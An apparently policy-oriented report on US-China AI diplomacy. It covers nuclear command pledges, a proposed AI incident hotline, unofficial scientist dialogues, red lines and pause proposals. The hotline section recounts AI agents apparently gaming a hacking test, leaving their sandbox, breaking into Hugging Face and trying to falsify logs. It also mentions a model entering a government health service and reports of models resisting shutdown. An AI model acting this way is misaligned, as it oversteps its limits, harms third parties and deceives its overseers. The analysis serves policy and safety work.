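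The A Coruña declaration committed states to less on nuclear weapons, yet the United States joined China in not endorsing it. An international commission had recommended a binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but the final text left the subject out, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). Of the 85 states that attended, 40 had endorsed the declaration by late February, and a later list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) includes 45. Delegates attributed some of the hesitation to tensions between Washington and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

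The American vote on nuclear command looks the strangest, because the United States opposed a resolution close to what it had promised in 2022. The General Assembly demanded that states maintain "human control and oversight" over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations record. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reported that the resolution passed by 118 votes to nine, with 44 abstentions, and that the United States, Russia, North Korea, Britain and France voted against it.

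The vote doesn't show that the United States now wants machines to control its nuclear weapons. Explaining its opposition to the broader resolution on military AI, the American delegation said the United States would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI" and warned of a "global governance regime". Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the US vote on nuclear command as part of the same outlook. The nuclear resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also began by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

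China's record is more mixed. It did not join the Seoul declaration but accepted the Lima sentence, and it abstained on the UN's nuclear text when the United States voted no. At A Coruña, its representative promised more exchanges and cooperation on governing military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, but China did not sign. Both governments seem more willing to accept a sentence they negotiate with each other than a text others drafted.

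### Whether the pledges matter

Sceptics can cite Sullivan's remark to reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. American presidents and Chinese leaders guard their personal authority over nuclear weapons, so they give up very little by promising to keep it. Sullivan also admitted that he had no assurance the Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

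Neither side has visibly given anything up under the Shenzhen understanding. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and neither government has announced cancelling a weapon or changing its orders. Seven weeks before the summit, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills to preserve human accountability and judgement in the US armed forces, but Congress has not passed them. Checking compliance would be hard because a software update could remove the step at which a human approves a strike.

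The best argument for the pledges is that they are easier to make before governments depend on the weapons. In the 1980s, Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system for nuclear retaliation but settled on one that left the last step to officers in a bunker, according to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009). A future government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack could be tempted to automate that step too. An adviser who opposed the idea could then cite a statement that both presidents had approved.

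Sullivan argued on more diplomatic grounds that the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in these fields. He thought they had to begin with basic principles. The Lima sentence gave them a first agreed text, but they did not build on it the following year. Bessent's account of Shenzhen broadens the subject without making the rule any clearer.

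The Lima statement is narrower than the Shenzhen one but worth more, because both governments published it and an order to let software launch a nuclear weapon would plainly break it. A comparable rule for other weapons would need to define a major operation and specify what a commander must know before approving a strike. Liao says there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war, and negotiators would need those before drafting anything more precise.

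## A channel for reporting AI incidents

An incident channel has to work at any hour, while something is going wrong and nobody yet knows how bad it is, whereas officials can schedule a dialogue months ahead. Each government therefore has to name an office in advance to send and receive messages. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel, but by December neither had said publicly who would answer it.

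*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published less than three weeks after the Geneva talks of May 2024, proposed either a dedicated line or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing ones. Ruhl argued that this would avoid delicate subjects such as chip exports. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent also left out export controls when he presented the American proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026.

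By then there were real incidents to discuss. In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI said it had no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The break-in at Hugging Face happened in July.

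### What the channel needs

Triolo wants domestic reporting rules first, because a government can warn another only about events it has heard of, and private companies run most of the systems in question. Existing rules fit this purpose badly. A California law in force since January 2026 gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Chinese rules from November 2025 require network operators to report serious cyber incidents to the authorities, in most cases within four hours. The Chinese deadline is fast enough, but the duty falls on the owner of the damaged network, even though the developer whose system caused the damage may know much more.

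The governments then need to decide which incidents to report to each other. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that did grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

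The Australian case would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, since nobody has reported serious harm. Triolo's test could produce a large number of notices, many of them trivial, while under Chan's a warning might come only after the hospital had closed. The governments could combine the two: technical staff would exchange notices about any unauthorised access, and would alert ministers only when serious harm looked likely. The governments would also need a rule for systems that belong to neither country. For example, Ruhl imagines China learning that an AI system in a third country has begun accumulating money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure.

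Someone then has to judge, within hours, whether strange activity on a network comes from a runaway agent, a human hacker or a fault. Triolo suggested dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulatory bodies.

The recipient must be able to tell that a warning is genuine, especially now that AI can imitate a minister's voice. Codes exchanged beforehand would help, as would a fixed form stating which system is involved, whether it is still active and what to block. The recipient should at least confirm receipt, because otherwise the sender can't tell whether the recipient has chosen not to reply or the connection has failed.

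Finally, both sides need limits on what they do with the information. The recipient of a warning that describes an unrepaired flaw in widely used software could use it to attack everyone else who runs that software. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

By December 2026 the governments had announced the channel but little about how it would work. In mid-November, EconoTimes noted that they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert. The Shenzhen summit two days later produced no public answers. Officials may have settled some of these points privately, but neither government has published a reporting threshold or a duty to reply.

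### If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company

AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data, while taking an OpenAI test of hacking skill. They were apparently looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The figures come from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI (2026) called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident".

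Suppose the agents had broken into a similar platform in China. The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The last column is a reconstruction.

| July 2026 | What happened | If the platform had been Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet | Neither government knows |
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Beijing may hear from the platform |
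| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | Beijing knows about it, but perhaps not whose agents were responsible |
| 19 | Monitoring software alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own network | OpenAI sees no connection yet |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face find the connection | OpenAI could tell Washington |
| 21 | OpenAI makes its role public | Everyone knows |

Washington could hardly have learned of OpenAI's role before 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about a test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the company found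 that agents had taken over an internal server. It shut the server down and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. A duty to report only serious harm to outsiders would not have covered these events, which probably looked like internal problems to the staff, but Sisson's category of unexpected behaviour during research would have covered them.

Beijing would therefore probably have known about the break-in first, without knowing that it was an accident. Hugging Face initially did not know who was responsible, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. But when it compared findings with OpenAI on 20 July, Hugging Face said its own investigation had turned up the address of an OpenAI server. Chinese investigators who found the same address could easily have concluded that a leading American company, perhaps with its government's help,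 was attacking China. Americans might have drawn a similar conclusion if the model had been Chinese. Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research non-profit EleutherAI, told The Washington Post, "If this was a Chinese model, it would be considered an act of cyberwarfare".

So the channel's first message might well have been a question from Beijing. The only honest reply an American duty officer could have given on 16 July was that Washington didn't know and would ask the companies. Even that could have helped. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. An American company might hesitate to send a list of stolen credentials to a Chinese one, so the two governments might have had to compare the credentials for them.

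It is less clear that Washington would have told Beijing once it knew. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, outside security experts and the affected companies, but no notice to any government. A White House official said on 23 July that Kratsios had received a briefing, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), so the government knew no later than two days after the public announcement. Members of Congress had to ask for more information. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) requested a briefing. OpenAI answered another congressional inquiry by pointing to material it had already published, according to a follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office.

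Washington probably would have warned Beijing once OpenAI had decided to publish. A few hours' notice would have revealed only what OpenAI was about to make public, and American officials could have explained the accident before Chinese newspapers reported an attack. If OpenAI had wanted to keep quiet, warning Beijing would have been a much harder decision. Officials would have had to admit that an unreleased American model could break into a well-defended company, and they might then have faced a demand for compensation. They might have waited to see whether Beijing could trace the agents on its own.

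### Earlier hotlines

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington handed its telegrams for Moscow to a messenger. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping the man would not stop to chat with a girl on the way, as Ruhl recounts. The next year the two governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried text, which gave leaders time to read a message carefully before replying. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty by mistake, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one government explain an alarming event before the other misreads it.

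Moscow and Washington also agreed on when to use the line. In the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971, they promised to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war, and to give notice of some planned missile launches. Ruhl suggests a similar agreement for AI, which could include notice of major training runs.

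The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998, a defence telephone link since 2008 and a hotline on cybercrime since 2016. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) shows that their record in crises is poor. In April 2001, before the defence link existed, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador's call. In February 2023, after the US military shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, the Chinese defence minister refused a call on the defence link from his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. American defence officials had also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts in 2022, during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to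 Taiwan.

An older case is closer to an incident with a runaway AI agent, because the side that caused the damage did so by accident and wanted to explain. In 1999 American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. President Bill Clinton telephoned to explain, but the line was of no use at first because President Jiang Zemin refused to take his call for several days.

The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020, when Beijing feared an American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

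### When silence is useful

A hotline speeds up messages but doesn't give either government a reason to answer. Freeman and McFarland explain why Beijing often prefers to wait. Chinese strategists describe crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, and a quick, reassuring answer would give up some of that leverage. Beijing also suspects that reliable hotlines would encourage the United States to take more risks near China, much as seatbelts might encourage drivers to speed. Even an official who wanted to answer might have to wait days for the top leaders to settle on a position, and could face charges of foreign influence for speaking without permission.

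In 2020 Beijing had more to gain from listening because it feared an imminent attack. During an AI incident, the value of talking would depend heavily on whether the system was still active. If an agent were moving through Chinese hospitals, Beijing would want the list of addresses to block within minutes. Once the agent had stopped, both governments would have more reason to stay silent. The injured government could hold on to its grievance, and the other could hope that nobody traced the agent. The Hugging Face break-in had ended a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so by then neither government would have had much urgent reason to talk.

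Better design could make warnings easier to answer. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's idea of a text-based line with a way to acknowledge a message without formally replying. A lower-level official could then confirm that a warning had arrived without committing the leadership to anything. Regular use might also help. Operators tested the Moscow line every hour, and American and Chinese staff could exchange notices about minor incidents so that a serious warning would not be their first contact.

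Nobody knows how much difference a channel for reporting AI incidents would make. *Call me maybe*, Ruhl's study for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, found little empirical evidence on whether hotlines work. Ruhl notes that most crisis messages are classified. Historians also cannot observe how a crisis would have gone without a hotline.

### Revealing weakness, and lying

A warning can reveal sensitive information about the country that sends it. If Washington reports that an American AI agent has escaped, it also reveals something about what the newest American models can do and how poorly a company was monitoring them. If Beijing reports an intrusion, it reveals which of its systems failed and how quickly its defenders noticed. Chan has suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. This seems workable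 for a first warning, because the recipient needs to know what to disconnect long before it needs to know how the agent got in.

Deception is harder to deal with. A government could attack deliberately and then blame a runaway agent, or send a false alarm to make its rival shut down a network. An honest government could also pass on false information unknowingly, because agents may tamper with logs, as OpenAI's agents tried to do (Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Finding out what happened takes time. Three investigators for METR and its partner, Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (full report by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI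 publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

The recipient can check part of a warning much sooner. OpenAI and Hugging Face confirmed their connection within a day by comparing stolen credentials and server addresses. Beijing could check a similar list from Washington against its own records before deciding whether to believe the rest of the message. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to hand over an accurate list, because the victim could use it to shut the attacker out. But an attacker who had already copied everything it wanted would lose little by sending the list and falsely claiming the intrusion was an accident.

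## Unofficial meetings of scientists, companies and former officials

Between the official talks of May 2024 and those of September 2026, American and Chinese scientists and former officials kept meeting to discuss AI, in Venice, Shanghai, London and elsewhere. *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, by Kimmel, a former US diplomat, cites a count by the research group Concordia AI of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. The organisers hope to influence policy, but it is much harder to show that a government acted on the discussions than that they took place.

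### What unofficial talks can and cannot do

The main advantage of unofficial talks is that governments can disown them. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in one such dialogue, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that participants explore where policies might overlap, and governments then use the ideas or walk away. A Chinese professor can ask what should happen if an AI-guided weapon sinks the wrong ship without making anyone wonder whether Beijing is preparing an excuse. Participants also have more time than people in government, who Edelman said cannot spend 100 hours on a dialogue or write 50-page studies of every question.

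Participants can also keep meeting during a diplomatic freeze, although it still affects them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who helped start a dialogue with the Brookings Institution, said new sanctions made the meetings harder.

Participants in unofficial meetings cannot promise anything on a government's behalf, and often cannot describe its plans. At a public event recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), a journalist asked how the US and Chinese militaries' approaches to AI compared. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, replied that no one in the dialogue could speak for either military.

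People who choose to attend such meetings may also be too hopeful about what governments will accept. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of negotiating with China, and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety, to rate 12 topics for official talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the 13 through his own contacts, so the ratings are weak evidence, but it makes sense that people who have watched agreements with China fail would expect less.

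### Kissinger and the companies, 2023

Henry Kissinger, who had arranged the American opening to China in the early 1970s, was 100 years old when he met Xi in Beijing on 20 July 2023. He held no office, but Chinese leaders still received him as an old friend. That October he and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison published *The Path to AI Arms Control* in the magazine Foreign Affairs. They urged Biden and Xi to discuss AI privately at their coming summit. Each would explain how he saw the dangers and what he was doing to keep his country's companies from exporting those dangers. They also wanted an advisory group of American and Chinese scientists to prepare the next round of talks.

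A month later, at Woodside, the presidents agreed to official talks but announced no advisory group. Kissinger died two weeks after the summit. The article may have helped bring about the talks, but Biden's officials already had similar plans. Sullivan had said in a June 2023 speech that Washington would seek a global accord against letting AI authorise the use of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.

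Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere also held two private meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva, in July and October 2023. The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly in the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. The Financial Times revealed them in January 2024, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

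The technology newsletter Ben's Bites reported that the Chinese side included people from Tsinghua but that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not attend, so these were not really talks between rival companies. It also reported that the American, British and Chinese governments knew about the meetings. Its short summary gets the year wrong, so it is a weak source for these details. One participant said later meetings would focus on technical proposals for making AI fit each society's laws and culture, according to The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024). Neither meeting seems to have produced a published text or led to any known policy.

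### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are much better documented, because participants sign a public statement at each meeting. Four scientists started the series: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

| Place | Date | What the participants called for |
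|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Global action on AI safety |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice | September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, and proof of safety from developers |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Cooperation to keep advanced AI under human control |
| London | 17–19 April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-aided cyber and biological attacks |

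The red lines describe things no AI system should do. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a system should not:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
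- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

Words such as "unduly" and "serious" are open to interpretation. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, they carried out a cyberattack on their own, but they crossed the fourth line only if the damage was serious enough. Their attempt to falsify logs looks like the deception described in the fifth line, though one episode does not show that they could consistently mislead their designers.

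The signatories also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a set size, and developers could sell abroad only if their country's rules passed an international audit. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. IDAIS's Venice statement, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, added that developers should have to show their own national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. The scientists also proposed that national safety authorities prepare together for emergencies, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

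In Shanghai the following summer, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and 20 others signed a statement on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend (Pandaily, *AI ‘Godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton Urges Global AI Cooperation at WAIC 2025*).

The scientists had some access to power in China. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, among the 24 people who signed the red lines. According to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the Beijing meeting. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", though that does not mean they intended to carry it out.

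The nearest thing to a result of these meetings is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces it to years of work by a small group of Chinese scientists and policy figures, some of whom attended the Bletchley summit or signed an international statement on extinction risk. Its members include Tsinghua and the Beijing Academy of AI, which helped to organise the red lines meeting. International contact therefore seems to have helped people in China who wanted such a body, though it is hard to isolate IDAIS's contribution.

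Some of the scientists' concerns also appear in later Chinese documents. TC260, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity, has identified self-improvement and deception as risks, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence. TC260 also cited industry reports of models resisting shutdown, so its staff could have reached their view independently of the red lines. In July 2026 Xi publicly mentioned the loss of control of AI for the first time on record, but contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* said he may not have meant what AI safety researchers mean by it.

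### Meetings in 2026

By the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists had shifted their attention from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse them. They warned that within a year, criminals and terrorists with very little skill would be able to mount some cyberattacks that previously only states could. They wanted governments and developers to agree on legally binding rules setting the levels of hacking ability at which an AI system must be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), assigns the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination.

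The subject was well chosen, since neither government wants criminal gangs to shut down its hospitals. But the proposed delays could be especially awkward for Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, because the signatories considered delay particularly important for releases that can't be undone.

Others besides the scientists were looking for narrower subjects. In May, AI Safety in China reported that an expert at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy had called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed joint exercises and a way to communicate about AI incidents. Four months later, the governments agreed on an incident channel. The expert's proposal may not have led to the agreement, since Ruhl had published a similar idea in 2024 and American officials proposed the channel to China in September.

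Some other contacts in 2026 involved people closer to governments and companies. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists among its participants staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under China's industry ministry. Staff of government bodies from Singapore and South Korea also took part, so the exchange resembled Track 1.5. In March a delegation from the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, had visited Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

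### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Brookings and Tsinghua have discussed the military uses of AI since October 2019, mostly in private and in neutral countries. They had held 11 rounds of talks by January 2025. In the summer of 2026, Edelman and Xiao presented the work together at a UN conference in Geneva.

For the first few years, the two teams published nothing about their meetings. Before the early rounds, each wrote memos for the other on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, explained why at the 2025 event. If American officers think Chinese officers don't understand how unreliable an AI weapon can be, they may expect China to rush one into service and feel they must do the same. A memo showing that the Chinese team understood the problem weakened that reason to rush.

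The teams also worked through imagined crises. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, and at some meetings Americans and Chinese played on the same side. This got participants away from their prepared positions. It also exposed disagreements, since each team could see which dangers the other had chosen to write about.

Their most tangible product is a glossary, published in August 2024. The first six terms they discussed included "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams set each government's official definitions side by side instead of inventing a compromise. Negotiators can use such a list to find out early that two delegations mean different things by "autonomous", but there is no public sign that official negotiators have done so.

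Few of the lessons seem to have reached the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings had written a few weeks earlier that its dialogue was meant partly to help the governments deal with each other directly. But Ryan Hass, who runs its China centre and takes part in the dialogue, later called the official meeting "shambolic". He said the delegations had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and what they might achieve.

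### Did unofficial talks prepare the nuclear statement?

The strongest claim for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is that it influenced the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, made a cautious version of this claim in January 2025. He said both teams had agreed on the principle and were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed it, but he didn't say the presidents got it from them.

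Andrew Forrest, the Australian mining billionaire whose foundation helps pay for the dialogue, went further at the same event, saying the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is hard to believe, because the governments had already been negotiating for at least nine months when the glossary came out in August 2024, and none of its first six terms deals specifically with nuclear command.

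Brookings has better evidence in its own commentary from April 2024, seven months before Lima, which reported that the teams shared an understanding that humans must control the "final decision" to use nuclear weapons. The Lima sentence also covers only the decision, so it is closer in scope to the teams' formula than to the American promise of 2022, which included the systems that inform a president. But Chinese negotiators could have insisted on the narrower version for their own reasons.

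The unofficial talks may have taken the idea from the American government. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when the Biden administration made its 2022 promise, and Sullivan announced the goal of a global accord the next summer. Before Woodside, experts had already told Breaking Defense that nuclear command could be a point of agreement (*Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China*, 2023).

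Other unofficial groups also discussed it. From 2022 to 2024, two research organisations ran four roundtables on AI in nuclear command for experts from the five main nuclear powers and consulted those countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024). Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, told DefenseScoop (2024) that he hoped another dialogue, in Thailand in May 2024, would inform official talks on the same subject. If Chinese officials did pick up the idea from an unofficial meeting, outsiders cannot tell which one.

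In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) described more than a year of negotiation between the governments and gave unofficial talks no credit for the result. He called such talks valuable but no substitute for direct contact. He remembers the difficulty as diplomatic, because Beijing distrusted American proposals for reducing risk and agreeing would put some distance between China and Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere. Scholars could do little about either problem. Sullivan has his own reasons to credit the officials, but his account fits the known dates.

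The unofficial talks may have helped modestly, most likely by reassuring Beijing that its own experts found the principle acceptable. Showing that they did more would require a Chinese account of how Xi's government made its decision, and none seems to be public.

### The comparison with Pugwash

The usual model for such meetings is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in July 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. The organisation and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

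Historians can trace at least one Pugwash idea into an official negotiation. In the early 1960s the United States wanted foreign inspectors to check a ban on underground nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union resisted. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed instruments that would record tremors automatically. That December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy offering to accept a few such stations. The governments still could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and their 1963 treaty left underground tests legal.

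The nuclear scientists had an advantage over today's AI researchers because they could explain how to detect an explosion without revealing how to build a bomb, and their secrets belonged to governments that might choose to share some of them. In AI, private companies hold much of the important knowledge and guard it from each other as well as from China. An Anthropic engineer who described exactly how a safety test failed might also reveal how the company trains its models. The heads of Chinese AI companies also talk publicly about catastrophe less often than their American counterparts, according to the research institute IAPS, so there may be fewer natural partners on the Chinese side.

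Contact carried personal risks in the 1950s and 1960s too. Soviet scientists needed permission to travel, and a US Senate subcommittee investigated Pugwash for communist influence. Under today's US export rules, passing controlled technical information to a Chinese citizen can count as an export even if the conversation takes place in California. Published research is exempt, so an American can discuss a paper freely but may need legal advice before discussing an unpublished method. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department also prosecuted academics over links with China under its China Initiative. Several cases collapsed, including the one against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had faced criminal charges for a year.

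China widened its counter-espionage law in July 2023 to cover any documents or data that bear on national security, without clearly defining what that includes. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Meeting in Singapore or Geneva avoids travel to the United States, but an engineer from DeepSeek would still have to judge which facts about an unreleased model might count as a state secret.

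## What a pause would require, and who has proposed one

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has published a plan for pausing AI development. The existing plans come mostly from researchers, campaigners and AI companies, who disagree about what should stop and for how long. Some plans would forbid large training runs for decades, while others would only make companies wait between models. Press reports often don't distinguish between the two.

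### The choices that define a pause

Anyone drafting a pause has to decide what must stop, above what threshold, who is bound by the rule, how long it lasts and what ends it. A poor choice on any of these can make the others ineffective. If governments stopped only pretraining, the first and usually largest phase of training, companies could keep improving their existing models in later phases. A cap on compute alone would also become less effective as methods improved.

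In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a different yardstick, perplexity, according to *AI #196* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score usually means a more capable model. A limit on how fast perplexity may fall would cover progress from better methods as well as from bigger computers. But it would probably miss much of what a model learns later, when it practises tasks, and inspectors would need access to the model to check the score.

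The terms for ending a pause are just as hard to draft. A fixed date is easy to agree on, but the pause would then end whether or not AI had become safer. A condition such as "once the systems are safe" avoids that problem, but the two governments could argue for years over whether it had been met. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that a credible pause must therefore also specify who decides whether the condition has been met.

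These choices produce different arrangements. One is a timed moratorium, which stops a defined activity until a set date. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, called for one in an open letter in March 2023. A timed moratorium can start quickly because nobody has to agree beforehand on what counts as safe.

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a pause that begins only when a frontier model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Developers would test each frontier model. If one failed, its developer would stop certain work and tell the other developers, who would stop related work of their own. They would all resume only after analysing the danger and putting safeguards in place. For example, if a model in Hangzhou proved able to guide a novice through making a virus, companies in California would stop similar work too. The obvious weakness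 is that developers have a reason not to test very hard, because a bad result would halt their work.

Pacing limits speed and lets development continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, is its most prominent advocate.

A ban on superintelligence would forbid a system that does not exist yet and leave today's models in use. More than 50,000 people backed one in the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. Nobody knows which training run would produce such a system, so an enforceable ban has to stop AI development well short of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a treaty based on that principle.

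A standing right to halt would let development continue while governments or companies prepare the means to stop it and agree on who may call for a stop. Anthropic's June text comes closest to this, though the company did not say who could call for a stop. In a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of several AI companies asked the US government to help build the necessary tools.

| Proposal | What stops | Threshold | Whom it binds | How long | What ends it |
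|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, March 2023 | Training of stronger models | "More powerful than GPT-4" | All AI labs | At least six months | The date |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Work related to a dangerous model | A failed safety test | Frontier developers | Until the danger is under control | Adequate safeguards |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No number given | Not specified | Indefinitely | Scientific consensus and public support |
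| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Large training runs and some research | 10²⁴ FLOP | As many states as possible, led by the US and China | Possibly decades | Proven safety methods, among other conditions |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Frontier development, if the parties agree | Left open | Leading labs in several countries | Temporarily | Left open |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
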